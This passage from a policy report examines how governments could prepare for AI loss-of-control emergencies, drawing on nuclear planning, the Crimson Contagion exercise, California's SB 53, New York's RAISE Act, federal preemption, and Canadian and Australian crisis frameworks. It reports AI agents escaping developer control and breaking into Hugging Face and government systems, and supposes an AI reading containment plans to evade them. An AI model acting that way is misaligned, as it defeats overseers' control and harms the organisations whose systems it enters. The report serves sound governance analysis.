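Local refusal was one of several causes. The plant had gone far over budget, its backup generators had failed during testing, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had increased public opposition. Massachusetts used the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, across its border in New Hampshire, but the NRC licensed Seabrook in March 1990 and it opened that year. Refusing to plan could delay a plant for years, which mattered most when its owner was already in financial trouble.

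### What nuclear power supports

The experience with nuclear power supports having a permanent regulator with binding powers. Companies take emergency planning seriously when they cannot sell electricity without it. The NRC can keep an unprepared company's plant closed, which is a stronger power than the Y2K Council's ability to embarrass companies. The emergency planning requirement has also lasted more than 45 years, under presidents of both parties and through long periods when the public paid little attention to reactors.

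The same condition could also halt development. Suppose Congress required every developer of a frontier model to show reasonable assurance that it and the government could contain the model if it escaped. If nobody could write a convincing plan, the regulator would have to refuse permission, and development would stop even without a law banning it. Supporters of a halt might welcome this, but AI companies would probably press for a weaker standard, and the Indian Point case suggests that officials may approve a doubtful plan to avoid closing something valuable.

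Much of the nuclear system, however, depends on reactors staying in one place. The NRC can draw a 10-mile circle around a reactor and know which sheriffs, schools and hospitals are inside it, but an AI model can cause harm far from the data centre that runs it. If AI plans needed the consent of the places that host data centres, a county in Virginia could block a model that posed no special danger to its residents, while an Ohio city whose power grid the model could attack would have no say. An AI plan would have to cover the organisations that could stop the model or be harmed by it, such as cloud providers and electric utilities, wherever they are.

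### Crimson Contagion

Neither of those programmes had to manage a national disaster. COVID-19 tested the federal government's arrangements for doing so, only months after an exercise had revealed serious faults in them.

In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating an influenza pandemic. The main exercise, from 13 to 16 August, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and took it home, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case, when forecasts were for 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

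Participants did not agree on who was in charge. Federal plans named HHS as the lead agency, but some officials thought it led everything, while others thought it led only the medical work and FEMA managed the wider consequences. Participants followed the second interpretation, and state officials could not tell which agency to report to. HHS and FEMA each sent briefings to the White House and kept their information in separate computer systems.

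Presidential directives had helped create this confusion. A 2003 directive made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating federal operations in domestic emergencies. A 2016 directive let a different department lead in unusual emergencies but gave it no way to assign work to other departments or pay them for it. FEMA can do both in an ordinary disaster.

HHS also lacked money. It estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new influenza virus appeared, and extra funding from Congress could take two months or more to arrive. Officials were unsure whether the Stafford Act, the main disaster law, covered a pandemic, or how they could use the Defense Production Act to get supplies.

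States had trouble asking for help. They did not know which process to follow or why federal officials turned some requests down. On the first day of the exercise, HHS's regional staff asked on behalf of the New England states how to ration care if hospitals ran out of staff and equipment. They still had no answer when the exercise ended.

HHS and FEMA worked closely together during the exercise, and senior officials showed that they could meet remotely. The exercise also cost very little compared with a pandemic, and it revealed the main problems in four days.

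### The lead changes in March 2020

The head of the HHS preparedness office approved the findings on 9 December 2019, and the final report was dated January 2020. The administration did little about many of the lessons, according to a New York Times report relayed by HuffPost. It had little time, since the first American COVID-19 case came only five months after the exercise. Congress could hardly have rewritten the emergency laws in that time, but the president could have issued a single order settling which agency was in charge.

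Instead, the government worked it out during the pandemic:

- **21 January 2020:** Health officials announce the first confirmed US case.
- **31 January:** HHS Secretary Alex Azar, who also leads the White House task force, declares a public health emergency.
- **26 February:** President Trump puts Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the task force.
- **13 March:** Trump declares a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act.
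- **19 March:** FEMA takes over from HHS as the lead agency for federal operations.
- **20 March:** New York becomes the first state to receive a major disaster declaration for COVID-19.
- **11 April:** Wyoming receives one too, so all 50 states have a major disaster declaration at once for the first time.

HHS was the lead agency for the first eight weeks after that case. FEMA then had to take over while hospitals in New York were filling up. FEMA had regional offices, experience moving supplies, and a disaster fund it could use to pay other agencies, all of which HHS had lacked in the exercise.

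The declarations settled one doubt from Crimson Contagion, because Trump used the Stafford Act for a pandemic even though its definition of a major disaster does not mention disease. A future president might interpret the Act as broadly after a blackout caused by an AI system. The 2020 precedent is no guarantee, however, because every state wanted the money and had no reason to challenge the decision in court.

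### States bidding for masks

HHS had warned after the exercise that slow funding would leave the United States competing with other countries for protective equipment. In the spring of 2020, American states also competed with one another.

On 16 March, Trump told governors to try to get ventilators and other equipment themselves. Many did, and often found themselves bidding against other states, hospitals and the federal government. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York and Mario's son, compared it to being on eBay with 50 other states. Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts said his state had lost an order of about three million masks at the Port of New York and New Jersey. In early April, he had masks flown from China on a plane owned by the New England Patriots football team.

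The bidding raised prices without producing many more masks in the short term. It also favoured states with money and business contacts over those with the most patients. From the end of March, FEMA paid to fly in supplies for private distributors, who agreed to send about half to the places in greatest need. Trump invoked the Defense Production Act on 18 March but did not use it to order General Motors to make ventilators until 27 March.

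One national buyer, or an agreed rule for sharing supplies, could have kept states from outbidding each other. But clearer leadership would not have ended the shortage. HHS had found in 2019 that world production could not meet demand in a severe pandemic.

After a large AI-driven cyberattack, states and utilities might compete in the same way for replacement transformers or the few security engineers who can remove an AI agent from a damaged network. Officials could decide beforehand who gets help first. For instance, a hospital with only two days of generator fuel might come before a larger company that can operate by hand.

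### What COVID-19 supports

Crimson Contagion supports emergency planning within existing agencies, because a short exercise identified problems that later slowed the pandemic response. The pandemic also showed the main weakness of this approach, which is that HHS could recommend changes to laws and directives but could not make the White House or Congress adopt them. Exercises need a named official who must publish a reply to each finding by a fixed date, and a more senior official who checks that the replies are published.

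Having permanent agencies did not solve the problem either. HHS and FEMA both had experienced staff, but officials had not settled how to combine HHS's knowledge of disease with FEMA's knowledge of disaster response. A similar division exists between CAISI and the other two agencies, CISA and FEMA. If the government names CAISI as the lead for loss of control, it will need a way to assign work to CISA and FEMA and pay for it. Otherwise, it may have to change leaders during the response, as it did in March 2020.

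An AI system that resists control might read a containment plan and look for another route when officials close one, especially if the plan is online or stored on a network it can reach. A virus evolves, but it can do neither. Agencies could publish who is in charge and how to contact them but keep the technical containment measures offline. Exercises would also need a team that plays the AI system and adapts to what officials do. Crimson Contagion did not need such a team because its virus could spread only in the ways set out in the scenario.

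Plans can fail even against a threat that does not adapt. British officials had prepared for influenza and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, did not anticipate that COVID-19 would spread from people without symptoms. But an AI system may be easier to stop than a virus in one respect, because it needs computers and electricity, which people can switch off if they find the system in time.

### When the Force's time runs out

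The administration will have to decide what to do with the Super Intelligence Force after it reports in February 2027. The Y2K Council is a good reason to keep a temporary White House group a little longer. Such a group could settle disputes like the one between HHS and FEMA before an emergency. But the Council could close because the date had passed and most of the repairs were finished. AI developers will keep building new models, so the work of inspecting them and running exercises has no natural end.

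The Force could begin the handover now by naming the agency that will take over each of its jobs and borrowing staff from that agency to work alongside its own. It should close only after the new team has handled a realistic exercise without help. This would avoid a three-year gap like the one after Y2K.

Such a handover needs no new law, but the new agency would still depend on persuasion, as the Y2K Council did. If a developer refused to join a drill, the agency could publicise the refusal but, unlike the NRC, could not keep its product off the market.

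## How the US federal government and the states divide the work

When a federal agency takes over from the Force, some states will already have gone further than the federal government. California can already seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report a serious incident, New York will be able to from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar law. Some people want Congress to override these laws with one national rule, while others want a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. Emergency managers worry about whether the federal government will work with the states and towns that run the water systems, hospitals and emergency services an attack could hit.

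### What California's SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue.

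Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their own, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about any "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

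- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

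A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report, or that breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face these penalties.

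Under these definitions, a spy's theft of a model's weights would not count as an incident until somebody got hurt. The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the state said the attack did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stricter bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

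### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended Act uses California's two categories of developer and its definition of catastrophic risk, and requires the same frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

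The main difference is speed. New York's 72-hour period begins when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. So a company cannot gain time by delaying its official finding. The original text set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul's announcement of the amendments gave much lower figures, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

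| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened |
| Who gets the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
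| Who can seek it in court | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which knows how to deal with reluctant companies because it supervises banks and insurers. California chose its emergency office, which does not normally regulate companies but, unlike New York's department, runs emergencies.

### What California's emergency office can do with a report

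An analysis for the California State Assembly said the reporting system would help ensure that officials track and address severe events "in a timely manner". Sending the reports to an emergency office makes sense if they arrive in time to warn hospitals and utilities. But a report that arrives after 15 days will mostly help officials learn from the incident.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and lets it review those from the public. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also produce an anonymised summary of the reports every year. SB 53 does not give it the power to inspect a laboratory, demand a company's logs or stop a model.

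The office also needs people who can tell serious incident reports from trivial ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to sort incident reports among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since moved from the University of Oxford to the emergency office, so the office has begun to gain some expertise.

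Newsom now wants the state to have stronger powers. In September he asked the emergency office and another agency for recommendations, which he released on 18 November. They include:

- safety standards that the state sets, with independent testing during training as well as before release;
- reports on more kinds of incident, within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
- limits on recursive self-improvement;
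- a power to order an immediate shutdown.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain its system. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The emergency office would then investigate and update the state's safety guidance.

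This power could be useful because several of the largest developers are headquartered in California. But an order against a cloud provider abroad would be much harder for the state to enforce. The legislature also has to approve the plan, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be governor when it decides.

### Suing under older laws

California has also used laws other than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Bonta also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and pay penalties.

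According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has tested the state's claims yet. If the number is right, an investigation under a general business law uncovered incidents the company had not made public.

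### The case for keeping state laws

Supporters of state laws point out that developers have few other binding safety duties in the United States. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says that California, New York and the European Union require AI incident reports, and CalMatters describes Illinois's law as similar to California's. If Congress cancelled the state laws before passing its own, American developers would have no legal duty to report a loss of control to any American government.

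States can also test policies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called them "laboratories of democracy" at a debate on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Hugging Face attack, for example, showed that California's threshold was too high, so Congress can avoid copying it. Even OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

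SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that meets the accepted standard does not have to report to California separately. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives.

### The case for one national rule

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. California's rules could delay a model that Ohio hospitals want to use, even though Ohio voters have no say over California's legislature. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, warned in March of "50 different state regulatory regimes", according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at the December debate that inconsistent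 rules may drive some services out of a state.

A national rule suits catastrophic risk because the harm can easily cross state lines. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but agrees that the federal government should deal with these risks. Sending sensitive reports to one federal office instead of a dozen state offices would also leave fewer copies for spies to steal.

So far, however, the state laws on catastrophic risk hardly conflict. A developer that discovered an incident on 1 March 2027 would have until 4 March to report it to New York and until 16 March to report it to California, and it could send both reports on the same day. Schruers's main example of a conflict came from online safety, where some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it. His argument would be stronger if California limited recursive self-improvement, because a company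 could not easily build a separate model for California.

California's legislature evidently sees the advantage of a single rule, since SB 53 overrides any law that a city or county adopted in 2025 or later to govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The December 2025 executive order

The administration first tried to get preemption through Congress. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. A second attempt failed in December, according to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025).

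Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It put pressure on states in three ways:

- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose some of their share of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, specifically the money not needed for building networks.
- **Agency action.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify onerous laws, and the order also called for action by the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

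An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, so it cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. The Constitution, acts of Congress and agency rules authorized by Congress override state laws that conflict with them, and courts settle disputes about whether a conflict exists. Trump can send lawyers to argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, tell agencies to use their existing powers and withhold grants where Congress has left him room to. But a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order could still face a penalty. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York laws remain fully in effect.

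The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, but by May the work at Commerce, the FTC and the FCC had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law implicitly overrides state laws that conflict with it, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

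Colorado had already replaced its law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued and before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had other reasons, but the case suggests the threat of a lawsuit can weaken a state law even though the order itself cannot.

### From the March framework to a federal floor

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit state AI laws in ways the order could not. Under its legislative framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", or to penalise developers when someone else uses their products illegally. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers, their say over where data centres go, and control over the AI they buy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI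 regulation* (2026).

It can be hard to separate regulating development from enforcing general laws. Bonta's lawsuit uses a general law on business practices but targets how OpenAI tests unreleased models, which is part of development. If Congress adopted the framework's wording, OpenAI could argue that such a suit was no longer allowed, and a court would have to decide.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state rules on how companies build AI for three years, while leaving states free to regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fiefia objected to a three-year limit because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Obernolte later introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside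 audits and incident reporting. If "new" means adopted after the Act, California could keep its 15-day reporting deadline but could not shorten it to 48 hours.

Trahan's November version would set a federal floor, so a 48-hour state rule could stand alongside the bill's 72-hour one. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for this in September, warning Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. That would give companies most of the consistency they want, because states would have less reason to add their own rules.

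A federal floor still needs a rule for deciding which law is more protective. Suppose California required reports within 48 hours but only after an injury, while federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses. California's law would be stricter on time but weaker on coverage. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by requiring that each duty be compared separately. Companies would then have to report injuries within 48 hours and near misses within 72.

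States may act before Congress decides whether to preempt their AI laws. Democrats won six more governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Every new state law would make preemption harder, because more legislatures would stand to lose laws they had passed.

### The services that states run

Congress can override a state's AI law, but it cannot order the state's emergency workers to carry out a federal plan. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not force state officers to administer a federal programme. The federal government therefore has to pay or persuade the states to help, and Suffolk County's refusal to plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant shows how much trouble an unwilling local government can cause. This need for their cooperation is the main reason to treat states as partners,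 whatever Congress decides about regulating developers.

On 7 May 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to complain that the partnership had no adequate plan (Senate Democrats, 2026). The letter followed Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Technology companies were already getting early access to such models to repair their products, but Schumer worried about the state and local governments responsible for hospitals, power grids and water systems, especially small and rural ones with few security staff.

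He asked how the department would help them assess their systems, learn of flaws as they emerged, get each fix to the right owner and install it before attackers struck. He also asked about access to secure testing and about finding and training staff, and he wanted a plan by 1 July. Researchers had estimated that models this capable would be widely available in six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

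Trump's order of 2 June dealt with part of the problem by directing CISA to help rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools. But a town with no security specialist also needs somebody to install software fixes and check that the pumps still work afterwards.

Schumer was also concerned about the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which monitors threats around the clock and helps state and local governments respond to attacks. The Department of Homeland Security made it these governments' main cybersecurity resource in 2010 but suspended its funding in 2025, planning to move to a "new model". A non-profit runs the centre, which now relies on membership fees instead of federal grants. This keeps it open, but the governments that most need its help often struggle to pay.

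### What state officials said in June

State and local officials described wider problems on 23 June 2026 at a meeting of the National Homeland Security Consortium, which brings together associations of emergency managers, fire chiefs, health officials and others. According to the meeting summary from NHSC (2026), they reported staff cuts, late or uncertain grants and less federal support for training and information sharing. Several said states could no longer assume the federal government would be a reliable partner.

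They also discussed a May report from the FEMA Review Council, a panel Trump set up to propose changes to the agency. Most liked its broad aims of faster federal aid and stronger state leadership. But they did not know which costs would move to the states or when, and they questioned what a "leaner" FEMA would mean after the agency had lost experienced staff. Many of the changes would need new laws or regulations, so the uncertainty could last for years.

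These officials have an interest in asking for federal money, and the summary does not measure how much the cuts have weakened any state. Their complaints are still plausible, partly because several of them also described good recent experiences working with FEMA.

They also valued the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement under which states lend one another staff and equipment after a disaster. It works well after a hurricane because most of the country is unharmed and can spare people. In a cyberattack that could spread anywhere, a governor may want to keep the state's few security specialists at home.

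### One attack on water utilities

Suppose that in February 2027 a criminal gang sets an AI agent to attack small water utilities and leaves it running. By Saturday morning it has stopped pumps and changed chlorine doses at 60 utilities in Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky. The agent uses a frontier model that its developer runs from San Francisco. The work might divide as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Does the link exist today? |
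|---|---|---|
| Run pumps and chlorine dosing by hand | Utilities | Yes, where they have trained staff |
| Tell people whether the water is safe | Utilities and state regulators, using federal drinking-water standards | Yes |
| Notice that all 60 attacks have one source | MS-ISAC and CISA | Partly, because some small utilities may not be MS-ISAC members |
| Identify the model and close the gang's account | Developer | Mostly voluntary |
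| Pass the developer's warning to the three states | California's emergency office, then CISA | Partly: California may tell Washington but does not have to |
| Order a shutdown if the developer refuses | Nobody clearly | No |
| Remove the agent from the utilities' networks | State security teams and contractors, with advice from CISA | Yes, but specialists are scarce |
| Deliver bottled water | Counties and states, then FEMA | Yes, though federal aid can be slow |
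| Investigate and prosecute | FBI, the Justice Department and state authorities | Yes |

The weakest links are between the developer and the states under attack. SB 53 would probably not require a report unless the harm reached the catastrophic threshold. If the gang had directed the agent closely, the developer might not have to report even a catastrophic attack, because the law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A responsible developer would probably call someone anyway, but might not know whether to call the FBI, CISA or the three governors.

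The states and CISA could fix part of this without Congress. California's emergency office and New York's new office could agree that within an hour of receiving any warning of danger outside their own states, they will send it to CISA. CISA could then call the duty officer in each state at risk, from a list it tests every month. Developers could promise to call the same number about attacks that no law requires them to report.

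Enrolling every small water utility in MS-ISAC would cost more, and either Congress or the states would have to pay for it. Congress or the California legislature would have to pass a new law to create the power to order a shutdown.

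## How Canada and Australia divide the work

If an AI agent attacked water utilities in Ontario or Victoria instead of Ohio, the developer of its model would probably still be in San Francisco. Few companies that build frontier models are based in Canada or Australia. Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. A warning may therefore have to pass from a foreign company to a national government, then to a province or state, before it reaches the utility.

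### Canada's emergency laws

Canada's Emergency Management Act of 2007 makes the Minister of Public Safety responsible for coordinating federal emergency work. Every federal minister must identify the risks in their own area, including risks to critical infrastructure, and write and test plans for them. The Act does not mention AI, but a minister who thinks AI agents could threaten the power grid must already plan for that.

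Under the Act, when a province has primary responsibility for an emergency, federal agencies may respond only if the province asks for help or an existing agreement allows it.

Public Safety Canada published the Federal Emergency Response Plan in 2011 to cover all kinds of emergencies. The department whose mandate is closest to the emergency leads the federal response, and Public Safety Canada coordinates the other departments through a 24-hour operations centre. The plan has 13 support functions, such as transport, telecommunications and energy, but none for AI.

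Suppose an AI agent shut down part of the network of Hydro-Québec, a utility that the province owns. The work would probably divide like this:

- Hydro-Québec would isolate the damaged equipment and restore power, while the Quebec government led the emergency response.
- If Quebec asked for help, Public Safety Canada would coordinate it, and Natural Resources Canada would handle energy supply.
- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, could advise Hydro-Québec. To work inside the utility's network it would need a written request from the company and a minister's authorisation.
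- Police would investigate the attack.

So Quebec would lead, which makes sense for a blackout because the province knows its own grid and hospitals. But none of these organisations could readily make an American developer switch off the model or explain what the model was doing.

The Emergencies Act of 1988 gives the federal government stronger powers, such as directing people to provide essential services. It applies only to a national emergency, which no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. Before declaring a public welfare emergency, the federal cabinet must consult every province that the emergency directly affects. If the effects are confined to one province, the cabinet cannot make the declaration unless that province says it cannot handle the emergency. Quebec could therefore block a declaration over a blackout that stayed within its borders.

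An AI incident might not fit the Act's categories either. The Act defines public welfare emergencies as those caused by natural events, disease, accidents or pollution. A model's escape could perhaps count as an accident, but a gang's deliberate attack probably could not. For such an attack, the government would have to show a threat to national security, which is easier if the attacker is a foreign state than if it is a criminal group seeking a ransom.

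Provinces may also resist. The premiers opposed using the Act for COVID-19 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau consulted them in April 2020. The government has used the Act only once, against protesters who blocked roads and border crossings in 2022, and a Federal Court judge later ruled the decision unreasonable.

### Canada's work on AI risks

AI has appeared more in Canada's federal forecasts than in its emergency plans. The country's first public National Risk Profile, published in 2023, assessed earthquakes, wildfires and floods. A year later, the government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, included AI "running wild" among ten disruptions it thought the country should prepare for. Its report described possible events but did not assign anyone to respond to them.

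The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It funds research, partly through the research organisation CIFAR, and works with similar institutes abroad. It is separate from the American CAISI, which has the same initials. The Canadian institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or report an incident.

Some experts wanted binding rules. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, urged members of parliament in February 2024 to pass an AI law quickly. The government's AI bill died when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation.

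No known Canadian law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents. Canada's privacy law requires companies to report serious leaks of personal information, but the duty falls on the company that held the data, which may not know that an AI agent took it. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* links to a report that rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, so Canada has reason to want earlier warnings.

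### A lead minister for each hazard in Australia

In an emergency, Australia's federal government coordinates its agencies under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)*. The framework names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official for each of 13 hazards, from terrorism to space weather. AI is not one of them, although the framework's definition of a crisis includes events caused by technology.

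In Australia, the lead minister advises the prime minister, coordinates with other ministers and the states, and speaks for the government. Other ministers keep their legal powers. In the most severe crises, the prime minister takes over as lead minister and the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) coordinates the federal response, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

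The lead in an AI emergency would depend on what the AI system did:

| Event | Lead minister | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into important computer networks | Cyber security | Department of Home Affairs |
| Power supplies fail | Energy | Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water |
| A disease made with AI help spreads | Health | Department of Health |
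| Something happens that no existing plan can handle | Emergency management, until ministers agree on someone better | NEMA, on the same terms |

The last row is useful for loss of control because it makes someone responsible for coordination from the first hour. Officials could still disagree about whether that row applies. A model that copied itself across Australian data centres without damaging them might count as a cyber incident or as something new. The prime minister's department can settle this by choosing the coordinating agency, and can change it later. NEMA has experience coordinating responses but would need to get technical knowledge from elsewhere.

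A lead official also needs to be told about incidents promptly. The framework had already made the National Cyber Security Coordinator the lead official for cyber incidents when OpenAI reported its breach of the Medicare portal. According to Information Age, the report still took nine days to reach the coordinator.

Australia's federal and state governments have separate arrangements for cyber incidents that cross state borders. iTnews' *Govts agree to coordinate national cyber incident response* explains that these support each state's own system and do not replace it. Under a document from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2018), officials decide case by case when such an incident has become a crisis. That flexibility suits unusual events, but it could delay the response if an AI agent spreads quickly and has done little visible damage.

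In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian government said the crisis framework would guide its response to major AI incidents and promised to consider how to make roles clearer. After the Medicare breach, a review called for the agencies responsible for national crisis plans to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards they cover, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

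### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and expected it to start work early in 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The institute studies "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses the model. It tests models, shares what it learns with ministers and regulators, and works with institutes in other countries.

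GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that the institute's first publication was a commissioned study of what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. The study is relevant to power grids and hospitals, where a fault in one company's agent could spread to another's. The institute advises regulators but is not one itself. Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI, so the country's AI specialists and its lead for responding to a major cyberattack are in different departments.

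### What the parliamentary inquiry heard

Parliament set up its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, before the government knew about the Medicare breach. The committee's remit covered AI in general, including jobs, copyright and national security, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). By the time OpenAI appeared on 6 October, members wanted to know why the company had taken so long to tell anyone about the breach.

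Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thought it better to warn people, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it.

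By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for incidents. A government with that much money could not do the search itself, because OpenAI holds the records.

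Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman in early September, but Altman did not mention the breach. Kwon said Altman had not known about it, though others at OpenAI had. This is a good reason to make a named official at each company responsible for reporting, rather than rely on contacts between leaders.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would accept mandatory reporting, which should make a law requiring it easier to pass. LBC reports that both companies acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify the authorities. Anthropic said it had found no breaches of Australian government systems by its own agents.

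### The committee's advice and the government's reply

On 12 October the committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and giving security agencies early access to models trained in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The letter also called for clear reporting deadlines and monitoring of the risk that AI could help make biological weapons, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Jo Briskey of the governing Labor Party and Jonno Duniam of the opposition Liberals signed the letter.

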